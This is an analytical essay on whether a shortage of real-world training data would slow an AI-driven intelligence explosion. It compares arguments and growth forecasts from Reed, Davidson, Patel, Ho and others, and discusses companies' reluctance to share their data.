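Experts can write demonstrations, and AI can build practice tasks, only for work that someone understands well enough to describe and score. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that most valuable work isn't like that. His "Goodhart singularity" essay of May 2026 starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and AI companies, he says, don't have the records their models would need to practise with. He thinks a more efficient learner can't help where no records exist. He also thinks simulation can't fill the gap, because AI couldn't judge its own success and some of the information doesn't exist until people in a market act. He concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy.

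The name refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests without getting much better at the work those tests represent.

### Practice, and what carries over

Reed argues that models need to practise because today's models are so uneven. They could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but were nowhere near able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize's description of its own work, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. If models improve this way, he sees no reason why such patching would become unnecessary once AI does the research. The uneven transfer measured in RL experiments supports his view.

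Davidson accepts that trained models transfer badly, but replies that learning algorithms, the procedures that turn experience into skill, transfer well. Besides AlphaZero, he cites the transformer and the human brain in the Forethought essay. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, audio and robot control. The brain evolved for hunting on the savannah but can learn string theory. Automated researchers would therefore have to build a system that learns law and surgery quickly, but would not have to practise either themselves.

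Davidson's examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will work there with little data. Transformers work in robotics, for example, but still need a lot of data. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, points out that a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended tasks with one. Of these examples, only the human brain both transfers widely and learns from little data.

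Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that automated researchers could build such a learner. He finds it very implausible that a million copies of an AI without a child's ability to learn will, by numbers alone, solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that AI companies don't behave as if they expect this, because they teach models to make PowerPoint slides, which isn't necessary for automating AI research. That inference is weak, because a company can sell slide-making today even if it expects automated researchers to solve the problem next year.

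At a dinner, a biologist told Patel that she had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, her next small task will be different, and building a training pipeline for each task takes more work than it saves. Davidson's human-level learner would solve this problem. He and Patel agree that AI lacks this ability to learn, but they disagree about whether AI could invent it without already having it.

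### Tasks that nobody has recorded

Reed argues that for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps workers take. Programming is the main exception. He compares training on descriptions and advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Claude can write convincingly about strategy in the game Dominion, but Reed doesn't think this kind of training would produce an agent that wins.

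To convey the size of the gap, he asks how hard it would be to reach today's coding ability if the internet had never existed. He guesses it would take tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet. Will Depue similarly expects, in *A Stargate for Data*, that leading models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as at software engineering if they had equally good data coverage, and that the speed of data collection will directly limit the speed of automation.

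However, how much of the existing data is relevant depends on how well the learner transfers experience from one task to another. A founder raising money from investors for the first time has no practice at it, but she can draw on years of persuading people, reading their reactions and hearing them say no. The relevant data may be close to zero for a learner that transfers as badly as today's models, but it could include a great deal of what AI companies already hold if the learner transfers as well as she does. Reed could fairly answer that the founder also draws on decades of living among people, which no company has recorded.

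Today's models are far from such a learner. Patel estimates that a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models learn more from each token, but size alone can't make up the difference. In the usual formula for loss, making a model infinitely large removes only the part of the loss that comes from model size. The data could then be cut by a factor of about ten before the loss returned to its original level. People are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than the models, so Patel concludes that people must learn in a different way.

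Davidson doesn't rely on size. He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people, and puts more hope in in-context learning, where a model picks up a skill from material it reads while working, without changing its weights. This already takes far fewer examples than training, but it's inflexible and works only over short periods. Davidson expects the full version to need models that keep their working memory as internal "thoughts" instead of words. He also mentions synthetic data and a broad search for new approaches. He expects some combination of these to work, but that is his judgement of what a large search would find, not an extrapolation.

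### What four months of recording would buy

Under Davidson's plan, gathering the data for such a learner, if one existed, would take four months. In each occupation, 1,000 people would wear cameras for that time, yielding 4,000 months, or about 330 years, of working experience per job.

Whether 330 years is a lot depends on the learner. Suppose a person takes two years to become competent at a job:

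| Experience the AI needs, compared with a person | Years of recordings | People to record for four months |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 | 6 |
| 100 times as much | 200 | 600 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| A million times as much | 2 million | 6 million |

Davidson's plan doesn't require AI to learn as efficiently as people do. His 1,000 people are enough if the AI needs up to about 170 times as much experience as a person. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the plan takes 6,000 volunteers, which is feasible for accountants but not for a profession with a few hundred members. If it needs a million times as much, the plan is unworkable for almost any job.

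Money is a smaller problem. The 330 years come to roughly 600,000 working hours. If volunteers wanted an extra $10 an hour to wear the camera, recording one occupation would cost $6 million, and recording a thousand would cost $6 billion. Depue puts current spending across data vendors at about $7 billion a year.

Recording more people doesn't make each recording longer, however. Four months of an accountant's work may miss the end of the tax year. A manager who hires someone in the first month may not know by the fourth whether it was a good decision. A thousand such recordings would together show every stage of a two-year project, but none would connect an early choice with its result. Reed's insistence on "serial time" is most convincing here. Davidson himself says that skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who has them.

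### Why not simulate it?

Herbie Bradley, whose posts Reed credits with versions of the argument, says much of the dispute is about how well models can simulate the world. If they can do it well, they can practise most jobs inside a data centre. Transformer's account of the debate describes a catch-22 in which models can't write realistic data about a messy setting until they understand it, and can't understand it without the data.

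Reed gives two reasons why simulation would fail. The first is that AI couldn't tell whether its simulated practice was working. He notes that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on the programming test SWE-bench. Because automatic checks are this unreliable even for code, where tests are comparatively easy to write, he sees little hope of checking a simulated election or restaurant. He suggests in a footnote that only a real restaurant would be a worthwhile test.

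Reed's more speculative reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of people choose when they see it. Until they choose, the answer doesn't exist, so no company is withholding it and a more intelligent simulator couldn't deduce it. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He prepares for weeks, but within minutes his plan has almost nothing to do with what is happening in the game, because the other players do things he didn't foresee.

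The Hayekian point seems right about markets, but it applies to people as well. Even an experienced executive launching a new product has to guess what customers will want, watch the sales and adjust. The point therefore limits how much better than people an isolated AI could become at such work. It doesn't show that the AI would start out worse than a capable newcomer, as long as it could learn as quickly on the job.

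Davidson's main answer to the problem of judging success is that AI companies will have some real tasks to check against, information from customers and experts, and a very wide range of digital work. He proposes developing a learning method on coding and mathematics, for example, and then testing whether it also works on World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and "byzantine government IT systems". If it does, he thinks physical and social work is one more step of a similar kind. Sceptics think that step is different. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars, where safety limited how quickly each version could learn from the road, and a process that took AlphaZero hours has taken decades. Better sample efficiency would reduce the driving needed for learning, but a company would still have to drive enough to show that the car was safe.

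Bradley also objects that as AI takes over some of the tasks in a job, the remaining ones change. Even perfect recordings from last year may therefore describe work that nobody does any more.

### Could a perfect algorithm do without new data?

The AI researcher David Rein has proposed a thought experiment in which a company has a perfect learning algorithm. That algorithm could perhaps reach superintelligence using only the data the company already holds. If so, the apparent shortage of data is really a shortage of good algorithms. Bradley answers that the company may need new data to *find* that algorithm.

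Both can be right, since Rein's point is about what is possible and Bradley's is about the search. The perfect learner in the thought experiment would draw every conclusion that its data supports, but it couldn't recover a fact that the data leaves open, such as why one factory's pumps keep failing. It might learn such things faster than anyone once it was at the factory. It could start with the ability to learn, which is the part that matters to an explosion confined to AI research.

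Reed makes the same point as Bradley about continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. If automated researchers invented two algorithms for it, they would need a varied set of real problems to tell which was better. He quotes Bradley's warning against treating AI labs as "a black box separate from the world".

Each side cites evolution. Patel observes that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2% codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is too small to contain a trained brain, so people must inherit something closer to a learning algorithm than to a store of knowledge. That supports Rein and Davidson, because the algorithm turned out to be compact and general. Davidson adds that natural selection never tested it on algebra, whereas AI companies can deliberately test for transfer. Reed replies that natural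 selection did test it on a huge variety of real problems over a very long time.

Choosing between algorithms should take much less data than learning every job. To compare two algorithms, researchers could take 50 varied jobs, train both on a small set of records from each job, and see which does better on the remaining records. If the jobs were picked at random from the whole economy, the results would be good evidence about other jobs. But a data centre has records of jobs done on a screen, and results from those would be weaker evidence about nursing or negotiation. Bradley's answer therefore still implies a need for data from the world, but only a modest, well-chosen sample rather than Reed's economy-wide deployment.

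### Tacit skill inside AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI to get better at AI research, which happens inside AI companies. Davidson argues that if AI is weak at some research task, the company can watch it fail, write demonstrations and tests, and ask its own human experts. Reed partly concedes this in a footnote, where he exempts coding and some marketing, communications and legal work from his argument because a company like Anthropic is its own customer for that work.

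But he doesn't exempt AI research as a whole. He told Transformer that AI research consists of many skills that each take real experience: designing experiments, research "taste", coordinating dozens of parallel projects, running computing clusters the size of small cities, and making the chips. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He imagines every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. He suspects that the company would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that many such small delays would add up. He also expects automated researchers to be especially bad at inventing new paradigms.

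The chipmaking example matters less here, because a software-driven intelligence explosion would run on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Clusters and coordination matter, but both leave extensive logs and messages inside the company. Research taste is harder to capture, because logs record the experiment a researcher ran but usually not the ones she considered and dropped.

Meta's experience suggests that even a company's own records can be hard to obtain. In April 2026 it announced that it would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots from its American employees, because its models still struggled with things like dropdown menus, according to News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against it. By June, staff could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for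 an exemption, as Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Meta later suspended the project because too many people inside the company could see supposedly anonymous data, which reportedly included private conversations and performance records, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*. Meta was trying to teach its models only basic computer skills. Recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly, according to Transformer.

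In reply to the problem of tacit skill, Davidson argues that AI doesn't need to have all of it at the start. While people are still around, they will keep doing the parts of research that have little data, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Without people, the AIs would rely on constant checking and enormous amounts of thinking, which would slow them down a lot but might be manageable given their numbers and speed.

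A reader's comment on Davidson's essay identifies the weak point in his argument: good research taste has to be relearned as the frontier moves, from the few results available so far, and that takes sample efficiency. If so, progress might not accelerate until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, yet Davidson expects the explosion itself to produce that efficiency, and only late on. Whether AI's speed and numbers can make up for its lower sample efficiency until then is an open question, and records of other people's jobs wouldn't settle it. For the growth models, it is probably the most important question in this dispute.

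### Will companies share their records?

For work outside AI research, Davidson is more uncertain about whether organisations will share their data at all. A company's private records often give it an advantage over its competitors. It would lose that advantage if an AI company trained on those records and sold the result to everyone.

Many companies are withholding data from AI labs because they fear they could be training a future competitor. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from industries such as finance, biotech and energy, and that many firms in these industries don't trust them with it. According to a Japanese account of that report, HeadTopics' *「AI企業にデータを渡せば、将来の敵になる」 金融・製薬がAnthropicを拒否した理由*, one large American financial company turned down Anthropic's offer to build an AI agent together for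 free using the company's data. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) also attributes banks' reluctance to the fear of training a competitor.

Some customers won't let an AI company store what they type. NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears* reports that Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable promise to retain no data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that the drugmaker Novo Nordisk uses Claude but forbids staff to give it proprietary data, and that a large American utility cancelled a test when Anthropic refused to make a similar promise. Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data by default.

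These refusals are a problem for Patel's account of progress as well as Davidson's. Patel expects the main improvements after human-level AI to come from broad deployment. Agents would do specialised jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model, an idea he takes from Beren Millidge. A contract that forbids the AI company to retain anything would stop agents from bringing back what they learned. The agent could still learn inside the customer's own systems, as a comment on Depue's essay proposes, but that would automate the customer's work without improving the central model.

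AI companies are nevertheless working more closely with their customers. Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* cites a Barron's estimate that the two companies have about 800 engineers working inside client companies. An engineer on site can see where a model fails and build a practice task that resembles the job, even if the client shares no documents outside the company. Patel also expects diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot but the millionth might see nothing new. If he is right, a few thousand cooperative customers in each field could supply most of the benefit, and his position is closer to Davidson's thousand volunteers than it first appears.

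#### Deals, and reasons to hold out

Davidson thinks deals will happen because there will be so much to gain. AI trained on a company's records could be worth more across the whole economy than the company could earn from them. The buyer could therefore offer more than the company's expected future profits, perhaps paying in the buyer's own shares. The AI company could instead fine-tune a model on the records and let only their owner use it. The owner would keep its advantage, though the AI would learn more slowly than from pooled data. Davidson finds this arrangement more convincing.

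He also explains how bargaining could fail even when everyone stands to gain. Suppose Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because it now controls the one scarce ingredient. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, half of what they had before, so no pair wants to go first. A deal among all three would be unstable too, because at least one company must be getting $3 or less and could get $4 by pulling out.

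The example works because the AI company needs all three ingredients. Three banks that make similar lending decisions can substitute for one another, so an AI company that signs up one has much less need of the others. This is why Davidson expects holdouts to give way in competitive industries, where a single defector puts pressure on the rest. It also suggests that refusal would last longest at a firm like TSMC, whose knowledge nobody else has.

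Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' records is an example of a large data deal. The airline shut down in May 2026, and in August Google won an auction for its emails, spreadsheets, calendars and operational data with a bid of $10 million. IBTimes UK puts the archive at about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, which works out to less than two cents per message. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, after objections from the flight attendants' union and more than 120 members of Congress, Google agreed to exclude health, drug-testing and disciplinary records and to have an independent assessor check that the rest doesn't identify anyone. The sale already excluded passengers' personal information, according to CNA's *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*. The low price is weak evidence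 of what a healthy airline would want for its data, because Spirit had no business left to protect.

Brokers are also offering healthy companies six-figure sums for workplace messages and documents, sometimes with 48 hours to answer. Mondaq's legal guide *Selling Company Data For AI Training* describes several obstacles to accepting. A company's email contains other firms' confidential information, its privacy notices to staff probably never mentioned such a sale, and Slack's terms forbid outside app providers from training language models on data they extract through its programming interface. Davidson considers the law a fairly weak barrier, because companies already pass sensitive data to cloud providers and because fine-tuning can take place inside the owner's systems. His reasons apply better to his exclusive arrangement than to an outright sale, which is what most of the guide's warnings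 concern.

Buying data takes time even when the seller is willing. About six months passed between Spirit's shutdown in May and the judge's approval of the sale on 17 November, which is longer than the four months Davidson allows for recording every occupation in the economy. Google won the auction in August and then waited about three months for that approval. Many such deals could run in parallel, but the buyer in each would still have to wait for unions, lawyers and judges.

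## Forecasts of the pace once data is counted

The two most explicit forecasts of a software-driven explosion have no separate term for data. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their estimates for compressing the same amounts of progress into less than four months are about 40% and 10%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain. Software normally supplies about half of AI progress. On fixed hardware it would have to supply all of it, so three years of AI progress would require about six years of software progress at the usual pace.

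Much of this speed comes from a jump at the start. Davidson and Houlden begin when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model mostly gave estimates between 10 and 28, but they chose a lower figure, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements. Software has recently doubled about every three months in their units, so at eight times that pace, the first doubling takes about 11 days. At their median *r* of 1.2, the next few doublings get only slightly shorter.

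Chan and colleagues also forecast a high speed, but without a jump. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the recent pace. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, or an *r* of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The calculation ignores bottlenecks from compute and data and assumes *r* stays constant. For two of the three fields, the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1.

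The two forecasts differ more in λ than in *r*. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Davidson and Houlden's equivalent figure is 0.3, so the same doubling makes progress only 23% faster. With a λ of 0.3 and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration in Chan and colleagues' calculation would take about six years instead of 17 months.

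Data could therefore weaken the two forecasts in different ways. Suppose algorithms and data each supplied half of past software progress, and automation makes work on algorithms eight times as fast while people keep improving data at the old rate. Software progress then becomes 4.5 times as fast. If algorithms supplied only a third, it becomes 3.3 times as fast. Chan and colleagues' forecast has no such jump, but it depends on the acceleration continuing for nine doublings, so it is more exposed to data getting steadily harder to improve.

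### Davidson's two slowdowns

In a September 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson considered how far data might slow the progress he forecasts. He expects two slowdowns, one from the human-quality ceiling and one from techniques that AI has only just invented.

Filtering, rewriting, expert demonstrations and RL environments based on real software have all brought data closer to the level of the best human experts. They draw on skill that already exists in people or in things people have built. To get data above that level, AI has to construct better examples itself, such as an environment that teaches it to write better software than anyone has written.

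Successful attempts at tasks that experts can check but can't do themselves are already above the ceiling. Davidson also gives a reason to think the slowdown might be small. In many areas, data has been approaching expert level for some time, and software progress in those areas plausibly hasn't slowed. Existing measurements, such as Anson Ho's estimate for Epoch AI, are too imprecise to confirm this, and a slowdown of a third could easily go unnoticed.

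Davidson calls the slowdown from new techniques the "paradigm tax". He expects that AI will at first make up for its weak sample efficiency by learning from an enormous amount of human material, including RL environments, posts about current methods and code in current programming languages. Once AI starts inventing architectures, programming languages and ways of organising research, much of that material becomes out of date. AI that had matched people at using existing techniques may then be worse than them at using the new ones it invented.

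AI could write a paper about each new technique and add it to the next model's training data, but Davidson doesn't think that would be enough. Today's models learned about the transformer from a large and varied collection of tutorials, answers to questions and working code, and AI would have to write a similar collection for each invention.

A company could avoid the tax by keeping to familiar techniques, but it would give up the benefits of the new ones. It could instead offset the tax by improving synthetic data, by making training more sample-efficient, or by getting models to learn more from what they read while working. Davidson thinks all three are feasible. In the version of the essay in Forethought's newsletter, which includes his footnotes, he adds that AI should eventually learn new paradigms much better than people do, because thousands of copies could practise a brand-new technique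 in parallel, while no person has ten years' experience with it.

Both slowdowns would reduce a speed-up that is modest at first. Davidson roughly estimates that when the explosion starts, people and AIs together supply ten times as much research labour as before, making software progress about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast. If data problems doubled the time each software improvement took at this stage, software would progress only about one and a half times as fast as before automation, which might be hard to distinguish from a year of unusually fast ordinary progress.

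### When a slowdown stops the acceleration

Davidson illustrates his main claim with a two-step example. Without data problems, AI might take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, and the total rises from 5 months to 7.5. The second step still takes a quarter as long as the first, so progress accelerates just as sharply.

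This result depends on Davidson's assumption that data problems lengthen every step by the same proportion. The next table adds an invented third step to his example and compares that assumption with two others.

| Effect of data problems | Step 1 (months) | Step 2 (months) | Step 3 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Every step takes two months longer | 6 | 3 | 2.25 |
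| Step 1 takes 1.5 times as long, and this multiplier grows fivefold with each step | 6 | 7.5 | 9.4 |

If data problems add a fixed amount of time to each step, progress accelerates at first, but no step can take less than two months. This could happen if every new technique required a long training run or a period of work by human experts. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, though more efficient training would shorten them. If the difficulty itself multiplies, as in the last row, progress slows from the beginning.

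A fivefold increase is extreme, but so is the acceleration in Davidson's example. The growth models have much gentler acceleration, so a smaller increase would cancel it. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, progress stops accelerating if the difficulty added by data problems grows by about 3.5% with each doubling. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the figure is 31%. A constant 50% handicap would only delay their tenfold acceleration from 17 months to about 27, but if the difficulty grew by 20% with each doubling, the acceleration would take about four years.

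Davidson is right that a constant proportional handicap changes the pace but not the threshold, as in the worked model. His case for expecting the handicap to be constant is weaker, because he shows that human material is missing at every step but not that replacing it always takes the same effort. An AI may need to think for longer and longer to improve on its own best demonstrations.

The paradigm tax seems less likely to grow. Once AI can master a concept without a large human literature, it can use the same learning methods for every later invention, and Davidson expects the tax to disappear then. The human-quality ceiling threatens acceleration more seriously, particularly for skills such as research judgement, where AI can't easily check its own work.

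Passing the ceiling could instead make progress accelerate more, if the historical trend already includes a growing difficulty that ends there. Davidson raises this possibility in a footnote but thinks it less likely. For example, if this difficulty has been adding 5% to the length of each successive doubling, removing it would raise Davidson and Houlden's median *r* from 1.2 to about 1.7, and each doubling would take 8% less time than the last instead of 3%.

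Davidson would be surprised if the data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, but Davidson and Houlden's figures can be used to estimate the effect of such a slowdown. They put the chance of three years of progress happening within four months at about 40%, and within twelve months at about 60%. If everything took exactly twice as long, a year would bring only the progress otherwise made in six months, so the chance of three years of progress in one year would fall to between 40% and 60%. The chance of ten years of progress in one year would similarly fall to between 10% and 20%. Even if everything took three times as long, the chances would be about 40% and 10%. A slowdown of the size Davidson expects therefore wouldn't make a fast explosion unlikely, provided that it affects the whole period evenly.

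### Several more years, or a way around the compute limit

Tom Reed forecasts a much longer delay. He told Transformer that he expects small delays in collecting and using new kinds of data to add several years to an explosion. If "several" means three, the explosion in Davidson's five-month example would take about eight times as long.

Part of this gap arises because they are forecasting different things. Reed's essay is mainly about work outside AI research and gives no number of years. Davidson allows separate time for that work, and guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most jobs within a year of the explosion. With the longer version of his example, the total is at most about 20 months. If the transformation would otherwise take a year, Reed's delay brings it to about four years.

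Reed's "several years" is a guess about the combined effect of many delays, and Davidson's figure of one year depends on companies agreeing to share their records. Neither figure comes from a model. Reed's estimate is easier to defend for the whole economy than for AI research.

Ho is more sceptical than Davidson and Houlden about a very fast explosion, but his reasons concern compute. He gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would produce a 100,000-fold software gain within a year. Davidson and Houlden's forecast implies a chance between 20% and 60%, because a gain of that size falls between their three years of progress (a thousandfold gain) and their ten years (a ten-billion-fold gain). Ho suspects that much of past software progress required larger training runs, which fixed hardware would rule out, though he suggests that better RL environments might avoid this limit.

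If Ho is right about algorithms, Davidson's slowdowns matter more than Davidson thinks. In the worked model's example, fixed hardware halves the returns to work on algorithms but not on data, so data supplies two-thirds of the remaining returns. The new environments would also have to teach skills that no expert has, so Ho's way around the compute limit runs into the human-quality ceiling. If data became steadily harder to improve, an explosion that depended mainly on data could fade, while one that could also rely on algorithms would only weaken.

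### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more hardware or people. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

(returns to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points gained as algorithms improve) > 1

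They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is how many points a model gains when training compute rises by a factor of about 2.7, which is about 6.5. They assume that an equal improvement in efficiency has the same effect. The remaining number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional index point has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

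The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them nearly ten times as productive.

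Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though they don't rule one out in the near future. However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the most recent points may be worth more. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

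The 15% threshold reflects data only indirectly, through the estimate that efficiency triples. That estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, which counts gains from better data as efficiency gains. The threshold therefore assumes that AI can help improve data as well as algorithms. If algorithms supplied only half of those gains and AI couldn't improve the data, the returns to research would fall to 0.5 and the threshold would rise to about 31%. If algorithms supplied a third, the threshold would be about 46%.

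The estimate of past progress matters just as much. With Ho's more recent estimate of tenfold a year, the returns to research rise to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. On those numbers, the acceleration could already have begun. If half of the tenfold progress came from data that AI can't improve, the threshold rises back to about 15%. Faster growth in research effort would raise it further, and there are signs that effort is growing faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

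The comparison between 9% and 15% is therefore weak evidence about when an explosion might start. Plausible assumptions about data can by themselves double or triple the threshold, and a plausible change to the estimate of past progress can halve it.

The forecasts and estimates in this table cover different periods and outcomes, so different figures don't always mean that the forecasters disagree about data.

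| Forecaster | Assumption about data | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Data is part of software, and AI improves it as productively as algorithms | About a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about 20% for more than ten |
| Chan and colleagues | The calculation ignores data bottlenecks | Progress becomes ten times as fast within about 1.5 years, if *r* holds |
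| Davidson, for Forethought | Better data becomes harder to make, but by about the same proportion at every step | The explosion probably takes no more than twice as long and still accelerates |
| Reed, in Transformer | AI needs new real-world data, which takes many rounds to collect and learn to use | The explosion takes several years longer |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Better RL environments might avoid the limit on training compute | About a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a year |
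| Cunningham and colleagues | Past gains from data count as efficiency, but spending on data doesn't count as research effort | No self-sustaining acceleration yet, with a gain of about 9% per index point against the 15% needed |
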